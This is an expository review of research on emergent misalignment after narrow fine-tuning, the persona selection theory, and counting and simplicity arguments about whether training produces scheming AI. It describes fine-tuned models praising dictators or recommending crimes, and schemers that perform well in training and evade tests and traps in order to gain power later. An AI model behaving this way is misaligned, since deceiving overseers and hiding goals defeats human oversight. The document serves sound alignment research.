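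### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without telling the user. Afterwards, the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when the users in the training examples said they wanted the insecure code for a security course.

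How often emergent misalignment occurs depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

Other researchers then produced cleaner cases by training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports models whose answers were coherent 99% of the time, up from 67%, and found the effect in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it. An adapter is a small trainable addition to frozen weights, and a rank-1 adapter for a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix has 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice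 gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time to 168 prompts outside those domains, each asked eight times.

A model can fit a dataset of bad medical advice by learning to give bad advice either about medicine or about everything. Nothing in the data favours the general solution, yet fine-tuning tends to produce it.

### Why the general solution wins

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions directly in work published in 2026. They obtained the narrow one by adding a KL penalty that kept the model's answers in other domains close to the original ones. Training can therefore reach the narrow solution, but only with this added penalty. The general solution reached a lower loss for a given parameter norm (the size of the weight change), and its loss rose less when they added noise to the weights.

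A small linear model shows how such a difference can arise. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad answers is a weighted sum of two features that pretraining has already built. One has size 2 and is active on every question, and the other has size 0.5 and is active only on medical questions. Both weights start at zero, and fitting the medical training data requires the sum to rise by 2. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so the weights end at 0.94 and 0.24. The general feature contributes 1.88 of the required 2. Because it is also active on history questions, the tendency to give bad answers about history rises by 1.88 too.

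The purely narrow solution needs a weight of 4 on the small feature, so its squared norm is 17 times as large. Its density under a standard normal prior on the two weights is about 1,900 times lower. The preference comes entirely from the relative sizes of the features, which pretraining set before anyone chose the medical data.

It is less clear whether the real experiments show a prior in this sense. Norm and stability are plausible proxies for prior probability, since a Gaussian prior centred on the pretrained weights favours small changes, and a solution that tolerates noise fills more volume in parameter space. But both depend on how the model is parameterised, as the two-weight model showed. If the general solution also has a lower training loss, part of its advantage comes from the likelihood rather than the prior.

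In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training to look for a better-aligned solution. In most cases, models with a lower training loss on the narrow data were more misaligned in general. They then trained one model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules (29, according to a conference abstract of the study). None gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss. This suggests that the starting weights and the data matter more than the schedule, but the experiment covered only one model, one dataset and one kind of adapter.

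In the same study, the researchers recorded the model's internal activations on each test question before fine-tuning and used them to predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. The activations explained 20–50% of the variation between questions. Fine-tuning on different datasets produced different patterns of misalignment across the questions, so the starting model did not fully determine the outcome.

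Forgetting could explain some of the effect, even if the model infers nothing from the training data. Fine-tuning can overwrite earlier safety training, and the model may then return to how it behaved after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found a sign of this when they trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an internet forum. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted ones caused more.

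### Evidence from inside the model

Nadaf contrasts two explanations. In the inference account, bad advice is evidence about what kind of author the model is imitating, and the model revises its representation of that author, which it uses for every topic. In the accumulation account, training makes whatever changes serve the narrow task, and some of them happen to affect other behaviour.

Nadaf tested them on a 14-billion-parameter model that had not yet received any bad training. Nadaf gave the model identical answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences between the model's activations in the two cases defined a small set of directions for each of four domains, including code and medicine. These sets overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

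Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. A structure that existed before fine-tuning can therefore produce the misaligned behaviour, and fine-tuning did not produce it when that structure was removed.

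But the removal also abolished the narrow behaviour, so it may have prevented the model from playing any bad character, and it did not reveal a narrow solution underneath the general one. Nadaf also found little support for a simple explanation based on volume, in which fine-tuning uses the persona directions because they are flat, meaning that the weights can move along them with almost no increase in loss. The loss along them rose with the square of the distance, as at a regular minimum, and its total curvature was about seven times that of random directions. In the two-feature model, a large feature is likewise both steep and quick to learn, so this result fits an explanation based on feature size better than one based on a small learning coefficient.

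In 69% of groups of test prompts, the first gradient step made misaligned answers more probable when it was taken on insecure code than when it was taken on the same code with an educational purpose. The effect of this step on each prompt also predicted how far the model's answers to that prompt would shift over 375 steps of training, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. Much of this correlation came from prompts whose answers would shift under any fine-tuning. A step on harmless chat pointed more closely towards misaligned answers than a step on insecure code did.

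The models' written answers did not reproduce the original contrast either. Those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the educational version. This is the opposite of what the inference account predicts, although both rates are low and all the results come from one model.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four other models and identified internal features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting features in misaligned models almost restored normal behaviour. Fine-tuning on human-written documents related to these features did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did.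 The format of the training data seems to matter as well as its content, perhaps because an answer in a dialogue is stronger evidence about the assistant than a document by someone else.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turn the inference account into a general theory of how developers make AI assistants. The three work at the AI company Anthropic, and credit much of the idea to earlier writers. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and so gives it a distribution over what the assistant in a dialogue might be like. Further training supplies evidence. If the model learns to answer x with y, personas that would give this answer gain weight:

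P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) × P(y | x, persona)

This is a prior over behaviours, since each persona implies answers to every prompt.

The theory accounts for several odd results besides emergent misalignment. A model trained to use archaic bird names also put the number of US states at 38, which was correct in the late 19th century. Asking for insecure code in the training prompts largely prevents broad misalignment, because a well-meaning assistant would also comply with the request. Evidence from model internals also supports the theory. A feature that controls emergent misalignment in GPT-4o also activates on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions extracted early in pretraining still steer the finished assistant.

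A commenter on the forum copy of *the persona selection model* objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, the commenter argued, so a model that stayed friendly after such training would have seemed to confirm the theory too. One of the post's authors replied that the training examples look deliberate, estimating that about a sixth of them give everyone full access to a file for no reason. He argued that the relevant question is whether training makes malice more probable than it was before.

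A calculation shows where the two disagree. Suppose a coder has a prior probability of 90% of being careful, 9.9% of being careless and 0.1% of being malicious, and that these three types write a given security hole with probabilities of 0.1%, 10% and 20% respectively.

| Examples seen | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 8% | 90% | 2% |
| 5 | 0% | 76% | 24% |
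| 10 | 0% | 9% | 91% |

The critic's point about base rates holds after one example, but after ten the base rates no longer matter. The answer then depends on whether malicious coders are more likely than careless ones to write exactly this code. If they were slightly less likely to, thousands of examples would rule malice out. Settling the dispute would require comparing these likelihoods in the pretraining text, which neither side did.

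The same arithmetic is a problem for a literal reading of the theory. If each of 6,000 examples were just 1% more likely under a malicious persona than under a careless one, the odds in favour of malice would grow by a factor of about 10^26. The measured rates of 6% and 20% are far from certainty. Perhaps the selected persona is malicious only occasionally, or perhaps gradient descent gives each example much less weight than Bayes' rule would.

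Marks and colleagues themselves think it is too strong to equate fine-tuning with conditioning. Researchers have found features that appear only after post-training, although in one study these made up less than 1% of all features. Assistant-like preferences also show up in text that the assistant is not supposed to be writing. In one test, a user said a coin flip would decide whether Claude got a probability puzzle or a request to help poison a city's water. Asked to continue the user's own message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the outcome leading to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Its pretrained version typically had no preference in such tests.

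Their own argument relies more on inductive bias than on exact inference. Pretraining has already given the model a flexible ability to simulate people with goals, and adapting that ability is simpler than learning goal-directed behaviour from scratch. They expect this bias towards reuse to persist as long as a plausible character could produce the behaviour that training rewards.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that pretraining replaces a general preference for simplicity with a very different bias, one that makes complex human-like behaviour easy to learn. But it argues that no text describes how a benevolent superintelligence behaves, so a model that became superintelligent through reinforcement learning would have to extrapolate, and the training would add its own biases. Marks and colleagues agree that much more reinforcement learning could weaken the persona theory,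 but they had not noticed it becoming less reliable during 2025, when such training grew substantially. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) identifies a more immediate gap, that the theory does not predict how coherent a persona will be.

The critic in the comments wanted researchers to register predictions before seeing the result. Their record of predicting emergent misalignment is poor. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before publication found the effect highly unexpected.

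### Probing a model's inductive bias

Instead of inferring the prior from surprises, one can measure it. Keyon Vafa and colleagues describe a method in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Their inductive bias probe tests whether a pretrained model favours functions that agree with a particular theory of the world:

1. Generate many small synthetic datasets that are consistent with the theory.
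2. Fit a fresh copy of the pretrained model to each one.
3. Compare how the copies extrapolate to new inputs with the functions that the theory allows.

Small datasets leave most of the function undetermined, so the fine-tuned copies' answers on new inputs show which solutions the pretrained model is biased towards. This resembles estimating P(f) by drawing random weights, but it samples the functions the model learns from a little data rather than those it computes without any.

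The method can show when a model predicts well for a different reason than one hoped. Vafa and colleagues trained a model on planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' paths well, but it did not apply Newton's mechanics when they adapted it to related physics tasks. The probe's result depends on both the model and the fitting procedure, since a different optimiser or number of steps could change what the copies learn.

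### Giving a network a chosen prior

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors*, instead tried to give a network a prior of their choice. They used a Bayesian model that defines formal languages (sets of strings that follow a rule) and gives more probability to those with shorter definitions. They drew a language from this prior, trained a copy of a recurrent network on a few of its strings, and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would do better, and repeated this for 25,000 languages. The resulting network learned new formal languages from few examples, and learned some aspects of English better than a standard network.

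*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that McCoy and Griffiths's procedure supplies a good starting point rather than a prior. A prior is a distribution over hypotheses that continues to influence learning, whereas here the later training minimises the ordinary loss without any constraint. McCoy and Griffiths trained on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes over the data. When Well and colleagues trained for longer, the loss on new strings rose while the training loss fell.

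They also tested strings of n a's followed by n b's. After training on 1,000 strings with n up to 16, the network predicted the end of the string correctly only up to n = 38, whereas the Bayesian model it was meant to imitate learned the rule for every n. The original evaluation had missed this failure because it scored only the 25 most common strings, on which the network scored perfectly.

Early stopping offers a partial defence. In linear models it acts roughly like a Gaussian prior that weakens as training continues, so one would expect longer training to lead to overfitting. Well and colleagues object that this equivalence depends on assumptions their case does not meet, and that nothing would make the implied prior match the one McCoy and Griffiths chose. The same caution applies to a language model fine-tuned without a penalty, since its pretrained weights are also only a starting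 point.

The most direct way to set a language model's prior is to change its pretraining data. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cameron Tice and colleagues, which found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text led to better-behaved assistants, while adding descriptions of harmful AI led to worse ones. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) introduced a desired persona from the first token of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after both models were post-trained.

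## Counting arguments about deceptive AI

Emergent misalignment is easy to notice because the fine-tuned models give their bad answers openly. A model that had undesirable goals but behaved well throughout training would be much harder to detect. Whether training would produce such a model depends on training's inductive bias, and some researchers have tried to answer this question by counting the goals the model could have.

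### Scheming

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as an AI that understands how its developers are training it, and performs well in training to gain power later for itself or other AIs. In the usual story, the model has a long-term goal and expects training to change that goal if it performs badly. It therefore does what training rewards until it can safely pursue the goal. Many writers call this deceptive alignment. The term is narrower than dishonesty, since it excludes a model that flatters users only because training rewards flattery and has no further plan.

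Training data may not separate a schemer from an honest model, because both give the answers that training rewards. They behave differently only when the model has a real opportunity to take power, and training contains no such opportunities. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, compares this to a classifier trained to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. It could use colour or shape, and swapping the colours shows that networks have learned colour. Both rules fit the training data equally well, so the inductive bias determined which one the networks learned. Under Bayes' rule, more data of the same kind would not change the odds between two such solutions.

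Developers can try to add data that separate the two, such as fake opportunities to seize power. Hubinger expects these traps to expose some early schemers, but suspects that training against the exposed behaviour would mostly make a model more careful about when to act. Carlsmith is more hopeful about the period before a model understands its situation. During that period, a long-term goal lowers the model's reward whenever it conflicts with the task, so ordinary training works against it.

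### From many goals to a probable schemer

Carlsmith sets out the counting argument for a model that gets rewards for collecting gold coins within an episode, which is roughly the period over which training scores its behaviour:

1. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It has to want gold coins in this episode, something that nearly always coincides with them, or the reward itself.
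2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, staples or happiness for all time. Each of these goals gives it the same reason to score well now, provided that scheming works as a strategy.
3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers score well.
4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

Hubinger makes the same case by describing three people who all follow the Bible perfectly. Jesus Christ follows it because he has God's own values, Martin Luther because he wants to obey the Bible, and Blaise Pascal because he is afraid of hell. There is only one way to be Christ, and there are several ways to be Luther, who could rely on any of several equivalent Bibles. There are a huge number of ways to be Pascal, the schemer of the three, because he can care about anything.

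The condition in premise 2 may not hold. Carlsmith notes that training might keep changing a model's goals even while the model pretends to cooperate, in which case scheming would not protect them. The model might also expect to gain too little power later for scheming to be worth the effort.

He also has doubts about the step from 3 to 4, because it assumes that training is equally likely to produce each high-scoring model. Schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that could affect which one training produces. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat Mexican food because he prefers it. Similarly, most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, yet people build working cars.

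Carlsmith also gives an example in which there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the number of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome these odds, and a large training run may have over a million. However, this works only if something in training favours the non-schemer, such as a small difference in reward. If schemers and non-schemers behave identically and nothing else in training favours either, the odds stay at 2^100 to 1 even after a million steps.

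He therefore relies on a weaker version, which he calls the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training avoids them all. He admits that this is informal. His overall gut estimate is about a 25% chance that standard training would produce a schemer, given that it produces a goal-directed model that understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than a human.

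### Simplicity and speed

A separate argument is that schemers have an advantage because their goals can be simpler. Hubinger divides a model into a world model, a planning procedure and a goal. All models that perform well need about the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ mainly in how long their goals take to describe. An honest model's goal has to capture everything the developers want, while a schemer can have the simplest long-term goal possible. The gap grows as the developers' aims become more complex.

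Hubinger measures in bits how strongly the inductive bias favours schemers. If it favours them by 10 bits, they are about 1,000 times as probable as honest models, and a modest change to training might be enough to overcome the bias. At 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training completely. He thinks the bias does favour schemers, but does not know by how much.

Carlsmith thinks the advantage of a simpler goal is tiny. Any capable model already represents concepts such as honesty in its world model, so its goal only has to point to the right one. Even with 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label would be enough to identify each one. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal would save at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

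Schemers also have to do extra reasoning to work out that they should play along and to keep checking whether it is time to stop. Carlsmith supposes that the decision to play along takes 10 of the 10,000 steps of computation available for each input, or 0.1%. Even if a schemer could do without a concept like honesty, and storing that concept took a million parameters, it would save only 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. He concludes that the loss of speed probably matters more than the gain in simplicity, although both may be too small to affect the outcome.

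This comparison depends on why simplicity matters. If a simple goal helps only by freeing parameters for other uses, saving 50 out of a trillion is negligible. But under a prior proportional to 2^−K, where K is complexity in bits, a solution that is 50 bits simpler is 2^50, or about 10^15, times as probable, however large the model is. Carlsmith distinguishes these two reasons and finds the first more convincing. Researchers have measured priors close to 2^−K only in small networks that compute Boolean functions, and those measurements do not show whether each extra bit in a goal's label also halves the probability of a solution in a large model.

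Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but doubts that this will stop them from arising. His evidence is double descent, a pattern in which test error peaks when a network is just large enough to fit its training data and falls again in larger networks. Among networks that fit the data, the smallest has the least computation available and generalises worst. He infers that a strong preference for fast solutions would make models less useful, and that developers will therefore move away from it.

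The simplicity argument also implies that if training selected very strongly for simple goals, a schemer should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal, even if that goal had nothing to do with its training. Carlsmith finds it implausible, for example, that a model that learns to collect gold coins would end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen.

### The same argument predicts overfitting

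*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) objects that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new inputs, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on them. More functions therefore overfit than generalise, so training should produce a network that overfits.

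One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training set. A function drawn uniformly from these would correctly answer only about one in 20,000 new problems, but the trained network generalised.

Networks can represent solutions that generalise badly, even though ordinary training tends not to find them. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for errors on a separate set of examples and found many solutions that fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. These bad solutions were close in parameter space to the one that ordinary SGD found, which had a test accuracy of 98.5%.

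Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should treat all possibilities as equally likely without a reason to favour some of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, any event gets a probability of 50% if one divides them into the event happening and the event not happening.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method assumes a uniform distribution over a different quantity, and the problem does not specify which method to use.

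A defender could reply that indifference is reasonable for fundamental variables, and that an AI's goal is fundamental because it explains the AI's behaviour. Belrose and Pope answer that this requires a "goal slot", a separate component that could hold any goal and direct the rest of the system towards it. They expect training to produce context-dependent habits, and regard a goal as people's summary of the resulting behaviour. On that view, training doesn't select from a set of possible goals, so the number of possible goals is irrelevant. Carlsmith also doubts that goals and abilities will separate cleanly. But people sometimes plan towards aims they can state, and an AI that planned in the same way would have goals in a strong enough sense for scheming, even without a separate slot.

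Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, also gives a very low probability of deceptive alignment in AI systems powerful enough to transform society.

The comparison with overfitting shows that having more possible solutions of one kind does not by itself make training more likely to produce that kind, but it does not show that schemers are improbable. An overfitted network fails on a test set, whereas a schemer would pass, because test examples resemble training examples and offer no real chance to take power. A bias against overfitting therefore does not necessarily make scheming less likely.

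Belrose and Pope give some reasons to think that inductive bias disfavours schemers. Networks tend to favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it can escape. In measurements, random transformers almost never compute functions as sensitive as PARITY, which supports the claim about networks. But the preference varies with the architecture, and a pretrained language model already gives very different answers to prompts that differ by one word.

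### Counting parameter settings

In the comments below the essay, Hubinger and others replied that one should count the ways to implement a function, rather than functions or goals. Suppose a program has to fit in 100 bits of memory. A simple rule that takes 20 bits leaves 80 bits that can hold anything, so there are 2^80 ways to store it. Memorising the training answers takes 60 bits, which leaves at most 2^40 ways to fill in everything else. By this count, the rule is about a trillion times as probable as all the memorising programs together, and the argument correctly predicts that networks generalise.

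This count could still favour schemers. One commenter called the counting argument and the simplicity argument "two sides of the same coin". In their example, a program that begins "the goal is" and then reads the random bits that follow has a short specification but covers an enormous number of goals. An honest program must use some of those bits to state the right goal. The commenter granted that deception also needs the ability to plan, which most programs lack, but argued that any powerful AI would already have it.

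For a neural network, the corresponding measure is volume in parameter space. Suppose that 1,000 scheming goals and one honest goal fit the training data equally well, but each scheming goal has 1/10,000 of the honest goal's volume.

| What gets equal weight | Schemers against honest model | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|---|
| Each goal | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Each of the two types of model | 1 to 1 | 50% |
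| Each unit of volume | 0.1 to 1 | 9% |
| Each unit of volume, but training reaches scheming regions 20 times as often as their volume implies | 2 to 1 | 67% |

The number of goals is the same in every row, but it still affects the result. With 100,000 scheming goals of the same size, the third row would give 91%. The larger number of scheming goals adds about 10 bits to the log-odds of scheming, and the smaller volume of each subtracts about 13. The last row allows for the optimiser's own bias, which could equally well favour the honest model.

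Researchers disagree less about the principle than the titles of their papers suggest. Carlsmith says in a footnote that the space of goals needs a measure and that he uses "count" loosely in place of one. Hubinger says that researchers do not understand the inductive biases of machine learning very well. Researchers still disagree about what to believe until someone measures those biases.

A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argued that friendly goals will be a tiny share of possible goals under almost any measure, unless someone deliberately builds in a lot of information that favours them. The post's author replied that most DNA sequences that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse would not give it legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. Nobody knows whether training selects for harmlessness as readily, and the reply does not settle this. It does show why the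 share of possible minds with friendly goals is a poor substitute for studying the process that selects among those minds.

### Evidence about the relevant prior

The schemers Carlsmith worries about would arise when developers fine-tune a pretrained model that has already learned what training is, so the relevant prior comes from that model and not from random weights. Measurements on small random networks can therefore show that counting functions is a mistake, but they cannot give the missing ratio of schemers to honest models.

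Experiments on emergent misalignment from 2025 and 2026 give some indirect evidence. Fine-tuning tended to find a general solution even though a narrow one also fitted the data. This supports Belrose and Pope's view that the number of possible solutions is a poor guide to which one training finds. It also supports the worry behind the counting argument, because the bias favoured an outcome nobody had asked for. But these experiments compared two kinds of open misbehaviour, whereas a schemer would hide its misbehaviour.

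Other results concern the ingredients of scheming. Vetter and colleagues found internal features linked to deception, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a preference about the next request in Marks and colleagues' coin-flip test. But such a preference is far from a long-term plan to gain power, and neither result shows how much of the volume that fits the training data belongs to schemers.

Belrose has come closest to a measurement, in work with Scherlis that compared the volumes of a poisoned image classifier and a normal one. One could apply the same method to two language models that behave alike in training, after deliberately giving one of them a hidden goal, but there are three obstacles. First, the method gives only a lower bound on each volume, so the model with the larger estimate may not have the larger volume. Second, it measures only the neighbourhood of one trained network, but the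 counting argument is about all schemers together. In the invented example, comparing one schemer with the honest model would give a ratio of 1 to 10,000 and leave out the other 999 schemers. Third, even if we had the correct total, we would not know how often training reaches those regions.

Repeating the whole training process from different random seeds would avoid all three obstacles, because the share of runs that produce schemers already reflects both volume and the optimiser. If each run independently had a 25% chance of producing a schemer, 11 runs without one would be enough to reject that figure at the 95% level. Showing that the chance is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs. Even 11 runs would be extremely expensive for the largest models.

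The runs would also need a reliable test for scheming. Carlsmith identifies this as the main obstacle to experiments, since a schemer would try to pass any test of its behaviour. Tools that infer a model's goals from its internal activations could help, if researchers could check them against models whose goals they already knew. Even with a reliable test, 11 honest models would not refute Carlsmith's 25% estimate. The estimate expresses uncertainty about what training does, so it could mean a one-in-four chance that nearly every run produces a schemer. Eleven honest runs would be strong evidence against that possibility for the training method tested, but a more capable model or a different method could have a different bias.
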